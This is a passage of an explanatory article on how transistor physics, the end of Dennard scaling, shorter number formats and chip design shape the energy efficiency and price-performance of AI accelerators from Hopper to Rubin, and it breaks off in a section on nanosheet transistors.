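# Semiconductor physics and the prospect of more efficient hardware for AI

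## How does a chip compute, and why did shrinking it stop being enough?

AI systems run on semiconductor chips, small rectangles of silicon that carry billions of electrically controlled switches called transistors. When running AI, these chips mostly multiply and add. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called parameters, and it produces an output by multiplying its inputs by those parameters and adding up the products, layer after layer. A network that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes or generates performs about 200 billion operations per fragment, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training repeats this over trillions of fragments, with further arithmetic to adjust the parameters.

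Every operation uses some energy and occupies an expensive chip for a fraction of a second. The energy and cost per operation therefore determine how many operations a developer can run on a fixed budget and a fixed supply of electricity. For decades both fell largely because manufacturers made transistors smaller, which made them cheaper, faster and more energy-efficient. Transistors kept shrinking after the early 2000s, but because of how a transistor switches on and off, each new generation saved much less energy than earlier ones had.

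### A switch made of silicon

A semiconductor conducts electricity better than glass and worse than copper, and engineers can change how well it conducts over an enormous range. In a pure silicon crystal, nearly all the outer electrons sit in bonds between atoms, and at room temperature few have enough energy to break free. Doping, the addition of small amounts of another element, supplies mobile charge. A phosphorus atom has five outer electrons where silicon has four, so it adds a spare electron that can move through the crystal, and the material becomes n-type, for negative. A boron atom has only three, which leaves a vacancy, called a hole, in a bond. When a neighbouring electron hops into the hole, the hole moves the other way, like a positive charge. Silicon with many holes is p-type.

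Nearly all logic chips use one kind of transistor, the metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor, or MOSFET. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Computation Structures* (2017) describes the n-channel version, in which two n-type regions, the source and the drain, sit a short distance apart in p-type silicon. The strip between them is called the channel. A conducting electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a very thin insulating layer.

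When the gate is at zero volts, the channel is an energy barrier that electrons in the source would have to cross to reach the drain. A positive voltage on the gate attracts electrons to the silicon surface and lowers the barrier. Above the threshold voltage, enough electrons cross for a substantial current to flow, and the switch is on. *Transistors!* (Lundstrom, 2023) bases its whole account of the device on this barrier. Almost no current passes through the gate itself, so holding the switch open or closed takes almost no energy. A p-channel transistor has the materials reversed, carries its current by holes, and turns on when its gate voltage is low.

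### From switches to multiplication

CMOS, the standard way of building digital logic, pairs n-channel and p-channel transistors. The simplest CMOS circuit is the inverter, which turns a 1 (high voltage) into a 0 (low voltage) and a 0 into a 1. A p-channel transistor connects the output to the power supply, an n-channel transistor connects it to ground, and one input drives both gates. A high input turns on the n-channel transistor, which pulls the output down to 0. A low input turns on the p-channel transistor, which pulls the output up to 1.

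In either resting state, one of the two transistors is off, so no direct path runs from supply to ground. This made large chips possible. Earlier circuit styles drew power continuously, even while holding a value. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that switching to CMOS in the 1980s cut power use by a factor of more than 30, because even in a busy machine a gate is in transition only around 1 percent of the time. The inverter also produces a correct output from a slightly wrong input voltage. Without this, as Lundstrom points out, errors would quickly accumulate across billions of transistors.

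Adding transistors gives other logic gates ("gate" also means a small circuit that computes a logical function). One such circuit has two n-channel transistors in series between output and ground, and two p-channel transistors in parallel between output and supply. Its output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Adding an inverter after this circuit makes an AND gate, which uses six transistors and outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

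An AND gate multiplies two bits, because 1 × 1 = 1 and every other product is 0. Larger numbers need long multiplication. To multiply 13 by 11 (1101 by 1011 in binary), a circuit multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, shifts the rows into place and adds the columns. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, count 368 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. Sixteen AND gates, which multiply the bits, use 96 transistors. Four half adders, which add two bits, use 48, and eight full adders, which add two bits and a carry, use 224.

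The number of bit products grows with the square of the word length, so a 16-bit multiplier built this way needs about sixteen times as many transistors as a 4-bit one. This is the basic reason AI developers have moved to shorter number formats.

A real chip uses far more transistors than its multipliers alone require. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16), which store digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. That is about 540,000 operations per cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of the chip serves this format, which leaves about 50,000 transistors per operation, roughly ten times the 4,800 they estimate for a bare 16-bit multiplier. The guess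 is loose, but some error in it would not close a gap that large. The rest of the transistors control the arithmetic, store its inputs and move data.

### The parts of an AI accelerator, and three measures

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for this kind of arithmetic. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type that began in computer graphics; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more narrowly specialised. The main parts are similar:

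- Arithmetic units, in large arrays, multiply and add many pairs of numbers in each clock cycle.
- On-chip memory keeps the numbers in current use a short distance from the arithmetic. It is fast but takes up a lot of area, so there is little of it.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package, and holds the parameters and intermediate results that do not fit on the chip.
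- Links connect the accelerator to others, since a large model needs many chips at once.

Moving data farther takes more energy. In figures collected by Ho and colleagues, which vary with hardware and task, one FP16 operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while reading a single bit from separate memory chips takes about 5,000. At that rate, fetching one 16-bit number takes over 500 times as much energy as the operation performed on it. Designers therefore try to use each number many times once it has reached the chip.

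Accelerators are compared on three measures. Speed is the number of floating-point operations a chip performs per second, written FLOP/s. Energy efficiency is the number it performs per joule of electricity, written FLOP/J, which is equivalent to FLOP/s per watt. Price-performance is the chip's speed divided by its inflation-adjusted price. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, draws 700 watts and costs $25,000 delivers 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J and 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Comparisons are fair only within one number format, because the same chip does more 8-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones. The figures are also usually peaks, and real programs reach only part of them because the arithmetic units spend some of their time waiting for data.

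Speed, efficiency and price-performance don't always improve together. A manufacturer can raise speed by building a bigger chip that draws more power, but this doesn't improve efficiency. A cheaper chip with the same power draw improves price-performance but doesn't lower the electricity bill.

### What one switching event costs

The output of a CMOS gate drives wires and the gates of other transistors. Together these act as a capacitor, a store of charge, with capacitance C. To raise the output from 0 to the supply voltage V, the power supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, which takes CV² of energy. Half of this energy is stored on the capacitor, and half becomes heat in the p-channel transistor. When the output later falls back to 0, the stored half becomes heat in the n-channel transistor. Each full cycle therefore turns CV² of energy into heat, however good the transistors are.

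Multiplying by the number of cycles per second gives the power of a chip:

power = activity × C × V² × frequency + leakage

C is the total capacitance of the circuits, and activity is the fraction of them that switch in a given clock cycle. Lundstrom gives a few percent as typical, and Ho and colleagues use about 10 percent. The last term is the supply voltage times the current that leaks through transistors that are off.

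Voltage matters most in this formula because it is squared. Lowering the supply from 1.0 to 0.7 volts halves the energy used each time a gate switches, but it also slows the chip. A gate's switching time is proportional to CV divided by the current its transistors deliver, and that current shrinks as the supply voltage approaches the threshold voltage.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one until defects begin to spoil too many chips. At any time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore found that it had been doubling every year and projected 65,000 for 1975. His trend line ran through only five data points, according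 to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and cleverer devices and less wasteful layouts for the remaining factor of 100. Moore judged that this last source was nearly used up and expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean this slower rate. The law describes how many transistors fit on a chip at an acceptable cost, and on its own it implies nothing about their energy use.

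In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it behaves just as before. Their rule divides the voltages and every length, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor k, and multiplies the doping by k. The electric field, which is voltage over distance, then stays the same at every point in the device. To check the rule, they built transistors with k = 5, shrinking the channel from 5 micrometres to 1. The measured current-voltage curves closely matched those of the large device once they had reduced the voltage and current scales fivefold.

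Capacitance falls by a factor of k, because areas shrink by k² while the gaps between conductors shrink by k. Voltage also falls by k, so the energy of a switching event, CV², falls by k × k² = k³. Gates switch k times faster, so the clock frequency can rise by k, and the power of each transistor then falls by k³/k = k². But k² times as many transistors now fit into each square millimetre, so power density, the heat per unit of area that the cooling system must remove, stays constant.

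A typical generation used k = 1.4, which gave a chip twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times faster, for the same total power. The chip could do about 2.7 times as much computation per joule without any new idea in its design.

If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, the energy per switching event falls only by a factor of k, because of the lower capacitance. The rise in frequency cancels that saving, so each transistor draws as much power as its larger predecessor. Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, power density rises by k², or about twofold per generation.

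| Change per generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.51 | × 1.0 |
| Power density | × 1.0 | × 2.0 |

The third row matters most for electricity costs. Over five generations, shrinking transistors while lowering the voltage cuts the energy of each switching event by a factor of about 155. If the voltage stays fixed, the factor is a little over 5.

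Actual processors never followed Dennard's recipe closely. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts for compatibility with the rest of the system. *Integrated Microelectronic Devices* (del Alamo, 2007) lists system designers' reluctance to lower the voltage as one of two key problems with the recipe. Designers also raised clock frequencies faster than the transistors alone would have permitted, by cutting the work into shorter steps. According to the National Research Council, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 standard gate delays at the end of the 1980s and only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. As a result, power per chip climbed towards the roughly 130 watts that the Council gives as the limit of air cooling, and most of the room for further increases was gone by the time the voltage stopped falling for good.

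### Why the voltage stopped falling

To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers must also lower the threshold voltage, because the current through a switched-on transistor depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. But a transistor with a lower threshold turns off less completely.

Heat spreads out the energies of the electrons in the source, and the number with more than a given energy falls off exponentially. A few electrons therefore get over the barrier however high it is, and they make up the leakage current. Expressed as a voltage, the scale of the spread is kT/q, where k is now Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. This is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. Raising the barrier by that amount cuts the current by a factor of e (2.72), and cutting it tenfold takes 2.3 times as much, or about 60 millivolts.

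At room temperature, current below threshold changes at most tenfold per 60 millivolts of gate voltage, and only if all of that voltage acts on the barrier. In practice some of it is lost in the silicon, and Banerjee's lecture slides give 60 to 100 millivolts as the typical range for a tenfold change. Purer silicon and more precise manufacturing cannot lower the 60-millivolt minimum in a device that works by raising and lowering a thermal barrier.

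Below threshold, an ideal transistor's current falls by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage drops. If the threshold is 0.30 volts, the transistor still passes one hundred-thousandth of its threshold current when the gate is at zero. Halving the threshold to 0.15 volts raises this leakage by a factor of 10 to the power 2.5, or about 300. A less ideal transistor, which needs 100 millivolts per factor of ten, has a smaller increase of about 30-fold, but it was already leaking a hundred times as much as the ideal one before the threshold was halved.

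The National Research Council notes that when threshold voltages were around 0.8 volts, leakage could grow by a large factor every generation and still be negligible. It began to constrain designs at about the 130-nanometre process node (a node is a generation of manufacturing), and by the 90-nanometre node it was noticeably affecting the power consumption of whole chips. Dennard and colleagues had warned in 1974 that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They considered cooling the chip, which would make transistors turn off more sharply, but this would have disrupted other parts of their scheme. For most computers, the gain doesn't justify refrigeration anyway.

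So the threshold voltage stopped falling, and the supply voltage stopped with it, at a little under one volt. A higher threshold reduces leakage, but keeping the same speed then requires a higher supply voltage, which uses more energy every time a transistor switches. The Council estimates that total power is lowest when leakage is roughly 30 percent of switching power.

How much power leakage takes in actual chips is less settled. Lundstrom writes that the most advanced designs divide their power budget about equally between leakage and switching. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement of under 2 percent and note that forecasts from the early 2000s of leakage overtaking switching did not come true. Their own rough calculation, at 10 nanoamperes per transistor, gives 520 watts of leakage for an H100. That is close to the chip's entire power rating and would leave little for switching,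 so its average transistor must leak much less. The share probably differs so much because designers can control it by using high-threshold transistors where speed is not critical and cutting the supply to idle blocks. A low measured share may simply reflect a decision to keep the voltage up, so it does not mean that the leakage problem has gone away.

### What the industry did instead

Clock speeds stopped rising first. Markov (2014), in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling. In its consensus roadmap, the industry had once forecast 10-gigahertz processors at the 45-nanometre node, but processors at that node ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, which was an unremarkable speed for a desktop processor twenty years earlier.

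The transistor itself changed shape. As channels got shorter the drain came so close to the source that its own voltage began to pull the barrier down, and the gate lost control. For decades manufacturers had countered this by thinning the insulator, from 120 nanometres to just over 1, where it was only a few atoms thick and current leaked through it. In 2011, at the 22-nanometre node, the industry began to adopt the FinFET, in which the channel is an upright fin of silicon and the gate wraps around three of its sides. (The nanosheet transistor, its successor, has the gate on all four.)

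FinFETs restored the gate's control over the barrier, but they are subject to the same thermal limit. Lundstrom used published curves for a 14-nanometre FinFET to find that, below threshold, changing the current tenfold takes about 75 millivolts of gate voltage. A perfect gate would reduce that by only about 15 millivolts.

The larger change was in how chips use their transistors. Through the 1990s designers had used them to make a single stream of instructions run faster, which gets steadily less efficient. The National Research Council compares two Intel processors after adjusting for differences in manufacturing. The Pentium 4 is about six times faster than the older i486 but draws 23 times the power, so each instruction takes roughly four times the energy. Several simple cores do more work per joule than one complex core if the work divides into pieces that can run at the same time. Much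 ordinary software does not divide well, but most of a neural network's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which divides almost perfectly because every entry in the result can be computed separately.

Specialisation also saves energy. A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy fetching and decoding instructions and moving operands in and out of storage, and little on the arithmetic. A circuit built for one task can skip most of that work and pass each result straight to the next unit. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) reports that hardwired units can be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose designs in some cases, and the National Research Council shows a gap of about a thousand times for older chips. An AI accelerator can achieve only part of this saving because it has to stay programmable, whereas these circuits each do one fixed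 task.

Borkar and Chien also explain why such chips had remained niche. While ordinary processors kept getting faster, a specialised design risked being overtaken soon after it reached the market, and few programmers would rewrite their software for it. Once single-stream performance levelled off, that risk shrank, and designing for one kind of computation became worthwhile.

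## How fast have AI chips improved, and where did the gains come from?

AI accelerators have improved by about 40 to 50 percent a year in both operations per dollar and operations per joule. Better manufacturing accounted for only a small part of this improvement. Most of it came from shorter number formats and circuits built for matrix multiplication, and designers cannot repeat those two steps many more times.

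### Operations per dollar

The most complete measurement, a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, found that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. The study covers 24 chips from six designers. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars, so a chip that sold widely counts for more. Epoch's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives the same figure.

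Most of the growth came after mid-2024. Until then, while Nvidia's H100 dominated sales, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, replaced the H100. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and the GB300, accounted for 79 percent of spending. A trend fitted through a single change of generation is a weak guide to any particular year, but a comparison over nine years gives a similar rate. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Epoch puts the gain per dollar at 37-fold, or about 49 percent a year.

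Epoch compares chips that use different number formats by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, and either rate gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. Halving the width of the numbers therefore raises a chip's score only if the chip runs more than twice as fast.

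According to Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is faster than the original Blackwell chip at 4 bits but not at 8. Both chips reach 5 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) at 8 bits, while at 4 bits the GB300 reaches 15 petaFLOP/s and the original reaches 10. The original therefore scores 40 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second in either format, and the GB300 scores the same at 8 bits but 60 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. Epoch's comparison with the P100 is consistent only with the GB300's higher score. Refitting Epoch's quarterly figures with the GB300 scored at 8 bits lowers the growth rate from 49 to about 40 percent a year. The higher rate is right only for developers who can use 4-bit numbers.

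Prices add some uncertainty. In Epoch's data, the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, that raised its performance per dollar by a quarter, although the chip had not changed. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch prices these at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, without the large margin Nvidia charges its customers. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. An outside buyer would probably pay more, and a shift of spending towards in-house chips would raise average performance per dollar even if no chip got better. The study also counts chips when they are sold, and some may not be running yet.

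### Operations per joule

Energy efficiency has grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubled every two years, measured on 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The most efficient chips at the time were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at 1.4 × 10¹². Epoch has since expanded its *Machine learning hardware* database to more than 180 accelerators. Its *AI energy use* page, with entries as recent as September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40 percent a year.

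Such figures are usually compared with Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who found that computations per joule at full load had doubled about every 1.5 years for half a century. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”, is in IEEE Spectrum this month*, put the doubling time after 2000 at 2.7 years. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* (2016), he attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that the efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023.

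| Machines | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers before 2000 (Koomey) | 1.5 | 59% | × 100 |
| Computers after 2000 (Koomey) | 2.7 | 29% | × 13 |
| Supercomputers, 2008–2023 (Prieto and colleagues) | 2.29 | 35% | × 21 |
| Leading AI chips, to 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2 | 40% | × 30 |

AI chips have thus improved faster than computers in general since 2000, but much more slowly than computers did before then. This comparison somewhat overstates AI chips' progress, because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic throughout, whereas AI chips gained dedicated units for 16-bit matrix multiplication during the period, which is a one-time improvement.

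### A thousandfold in ten years

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributed an earlier decade of progress to four factors that multiply to give a thousandfold gain (*Hardware for Deep Learning*, 2023). The K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations a second when running a neural network, while the H100 has a peak of 4,000 trillion.

| Source of gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
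| Number format | × 16 | 32-bit numbers gave way to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones |
| Complex instructions | × 12.5 | One instruction came to start a whole block of multiplications |
| Manufacturing process | × 2.5 | From the 28-nanometre node to the 5-nanometre node |
| Sparsity | × 2 | The chip skips some multiplications by zero |

Ten years of better manufacturing gave a factor of 2.5, slightly less than a single generation gave under Dennard scaling.

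The factor for complex instructions comes from spreading the overhead of each instruction, such as fetching and decoding it, over more arithmetic. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction for an old 45-nanometre process (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). One 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy used for arithmetic. A matrix instruction multiplies small blocks of numbers together and does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic, which cuts the overhead to 22 percent of the arithmetic energy. Including overhead, each unit of arithmetic then takes about a seventeenth as much energy. Further gains from this source will be small, because removing the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the energy.

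Fewer programs can use sparsity. In the H100's version, two out of every four parameters must be zero, and the chip skips them. A model without that pattern runs at half the advertised peak, so the decade's gain for such models is about 500-fold. Power per chip also rose, so operations per joule grew by less than operations per second.

The first two factors, shorter numbers and architecture, are also hard to separate. Dally credits shorter numbers with a factor of 16, which matches the sixteenfold saving in transistors for a multiplier that handles numbers a quarter as long. The Next Platform, a trade publication, credits them with a factor of only 4 and architecture with 100. Designers use the saved area for larger matrix units, so the resulting speed could be credited to either factor.

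### Why shorter numbers save energy, and where that ends

A multiplier's energy use, like its transistor count, falls roughly with the square of the word length. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, about a fifteenth as much. The energy needed to store and move a number falls only in proportion to its length. Halving the length can therefore cut the energy of multiplication to as little as a quarter, but it only halves the energy of data movement, which is often the larger of the two. The adders that sum the products shrink less than the multipliers do, because a long sum needs more digits than any of its terms.

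The need for accuracy limits how few bits a chip can use for each number. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, a 4-bit number 16, and a 2-bit number only 4. Choosing those values well helps a little. Dally compared three 4-bit formats by their largest rounding error, which was 33 percent for integers, 13 percent for a floating-point format and 9 percent for one whose values are spaced logarithmically. But he also told The Next Platform that simply moving a model from 8 bits to 4 makes its accuracy drop steeply.

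Shared scale factors solve much of this problem. NVFP4, the 4-bit format Nvidia introduced with Blackwell, groups numbers into blocks of 16 and stores an 8-bit scale factor with each block. Blocks of tiny numbers and blocks of large ones can then both use all the available values. Nvidia reports that trained models run in NVFP4 are often within about 1 percent of their accuracy with 8-bit numbers. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so each number takes up 4.5 bits, and memory use falls 1.8-fold from 8 bits rather than twofold.

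A small test chip that Dally describes combines 4-bit numbers with a similar scaling scheme and reaches 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure at 8 bits. This overstates the gain from shorter numbers alone, because half of the chip's inputs were zero and it ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. By the CV² rule, each switching event at that voltage uses a fifth of the energy it would at 1.05 volts, the top of the range. But the lower voltage also slows the clock from 1,760 megahertz to about 152, so a data centre would need more than ten times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time, which few buyers would accept at present chip prices.

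Training a model in 4 bits is harder than running a finished one, because training makes many tiny corrections to the parameters, which coarse rounding can erase. Nvidia nevertheless expects developers to manage it, since its specifications for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, include a 4-bit rate for training. The company also projects that Rubin will train a model of 10 trillion parameters on a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, though a completed training run of that size would be much stronger evidence.

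Nvidia has turned to a new kind of sparsity instead of going from 4-bit numbers down to 3 or 2 bits. At Hot Chips 2026, a chip-design conference, the company traced its path from 8-bit numbers in 2023 to the 4-bit format NVFP4 and then to Rubin, whose hardware skips near-zero values, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia says most models need no changes to use this feature, and its benchmark results were similar with the feature on and off. The feature raises peak 4-bit speed modestly, from 35 to 50 petaFLOP/s, a factor of 1.4.

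One company's choice doesn't prove that shorter formats will fail, but going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and at most two more are possible. A 2-bit format with the same scale factors would use 2.5 bits per number. That would shrink memory by another factor of 1.8, but each number could take only four values.

### From Hopper to Rubin at one precision

Dally's thousandfold figure compares 32-bit with 8-bit arithmetic. Comparing chips in the same number format shows how much the chips themselves have improved since then. The table gives peak rates from Nvidia's specifications for Hopper (the H100's generation), Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra (a revision of Blackwell, used in the GB300), and Rubin. All are "dense" rates, which exclude any gain from sparsity.

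| | Hopper | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8-bit petaFLOP/s | 2 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit petaFLOP/s | none | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800–2,300 |
| 8-bit teraFLOP/s per watt | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.6–9.7 |

Rubin's power draw is uncertain. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in one of its systems, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the final rating at 2,300 watts.

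Blackwell was faster than Hopper mainly because it was bigger. Each of its two dies (pieces of silicon) is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and a fast link lets them work as one chip. Blackwell has 2.6 times Hopper's transistors and 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, so speed per transistor did not improve. Operations per joule rose by 46 percent. Blackwell Ultra lost some of that gain, at least at 8 bits, because its power limit rose while its 8-bit speed stayed the same.

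Rubin improved more. Its 8-bit speed is 8.75 times Hopper's, the product of three roughly equal factors: twice as many dies, 2.1 times as many transistors on each, and 2.1 times as many operations per transistor. The second factor comes mostly from denser manufacturing and the third from design, since more of Rubin's circuitry does short-format matrix arithmetic. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers gives another factor of 2, and full use of sparsity gives a further factor of 1.4. Together, these factors make Rubin 25 times as fast as Hopper on paper.

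Energy efficiency rose far less, because Rubin draws 2.6 to 3.3 times as much power as Hopper. At 8 bits, Rubin performs 2.7 to 3.4 times as many operations per joule, a gain of 28 to 36 percent a year over the four years between the two generations. That is somewhat below Epoch's 40 percent, but Epoch measured its trend at 16 bits. Rubin's 16-bit peak is 4 petaFLOP/s, about four times the H100's, so it is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient, a gain of 5 to 12 percent a year. These efficiency figures are peak speed divided by maximum power, and a chip may draw less than its maximum in a format that uses fewer of its circuits. Even so, Nvidia's main product line has clearly fallen behind the 16-bit trend.

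Nvidia has chosen to devote less of its newer chips to 8-bit integer arithmetic. The H100 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, and Rubin performs 250 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Blackwell Ultra also gave up 8-bit integer speed to gain 4-bit speed. Scientific computing has gained little as well. Nvidia lists the ordinary 64-bit rate as 34 trillion operations a second for Hopper and 33 trillion for Rubin. Much of the recent progress in AI chips comes from reassigning transistors from long number formats to short ones, so progress will slow once few long-format circuits remain to convert.

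Power also limits whole sites. Nvidia counts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, which leaves 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and everything that supports it. Nvidia estimates that cooling and other building loads add about 10 percent to the power the computers draw. That leaves less than 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, which must also supply the central processors and the network. If the higher power rating is correct, such a site could not run all its GPUs at full power at once, so it could not reach its advertised total of 700 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits (an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations a second).

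### What lies behind the vendors' multiples

Chip companies advertise much larger gains. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that Blackwell Ultra has up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight language model. Throughput here is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Based on the specifications in the table, Blackwell Ultra performs 1.25 times as many operations per joule as Hopper when both use 8-bit numbers. The ratio rises to about 3.7 if Blackwell Ultra uses 4-bit numbers and Hopper stays at 8 bits. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from sources other than the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

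Some of that factor comes from linking more GPUs closely together. Hopper systems link 8 and the newer ones link 72 across a rack, which helps with models like DeepSeek-R1 that consist of many specialised sub-networks spread over many chips. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* names this as a main advantage over Hopper. Software and faster memory also help. The underlying benchmark does not separate software gains from hardware gains; SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes it as a test of accelerators together with the programs that serve the models.

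An "up to" figure also depends on how quickly the systems must respond. An operator can process many users' requests together, which yields more tokens per joule, or fewer at a time, which gives each user a faster answer. Older systems lose more efficiency when they have to answer quickly, so a new system's advantage grows as responses get faster. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia, at Hot Chips, put Rubin's advantage over Blackwell Ultra at 10 times, and at up to 30 times when users demand faster responses.

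Nvidia had earlier used the number 50 differently, in its 2025 description of Blackwell Ultra. It multiplied a tenfold improvement in speed for each user by a fivefold improvement in throughput per megawatt, and only the fivefold improvement measures energy efficiency.

Nvidia advertises that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. The chips' specifications give Rubin 1.8 to 2.3 times as many operations per joule at 4 bits without sparsity. Nvidia makes a version of its claim for eight-GPU servers, and a footnote in the June datasheet shows that this result is a projection comparing Rubin with sparsity turned on to Blackwell with it turned off.

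AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, says that its racks became an estimated four times as energy-efficient between 2024 and mid-2026, more than double the historical trend. That trend is consistent with Epoch's rate of 40 percent a year, which gives a factor of just under 2 over two years. But according to AMD's footnotes, the result combines measured data with modelled estimates where final performance figures did not yet exist, and it includes memory and networking as well as arithmetic. AMD's goal is a factor of 20 from 2024 to 2030, or about 65 percent a year. It expects two racks in 2030 to match 570 racks from 2024 while using a twentieth of the electricity, which implies that each new rack will draw about 14 times as much power as an old one.

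Gains outside the arithmetic units are real, even if the most favourable comparisons exaggerate them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 analysis that rates hardware on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of peak arithmetic therefore grew about 1.8-fold.

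## What will the transistors due by 2030 deliver?

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, expects that by 2029 its transistors will do the same work with less than half the energy of those in N3P, the process used to make Nvidia's Rubin. Over about five years, that is an efficiency gain of 18 percent a year, which on a logarithmic scale is roughly half the recent pace for AI chips. Much of the gain depends on a new transistor shape and on moving the power wires to the back of the chip. Making transistors smaller contributes less than it used to.

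### A gate on all four sides

A FinFET's gate covers three sides of the silicon fin, but the base of the fin joins the wafer below. The gate has little influence there, so current can leak from source to drain, and the leak grows as channels get shorter.

A nanosheet transistor has a few flat sheets of silicon stacked with gaps between them. To make it, manufacturers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch away the silicon-germanium, and fill the gaps with insulator and gate metal. The gate then surrounds every sheet, and the sheets do not touch the wafer.

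Thin sheets matter as much as the fourth side. In a thin layer of silicon with a gate on both faces, the drain's influence fades over a characteristic length of roughly

√(1.5 × silicon thickness × insulator thickness)

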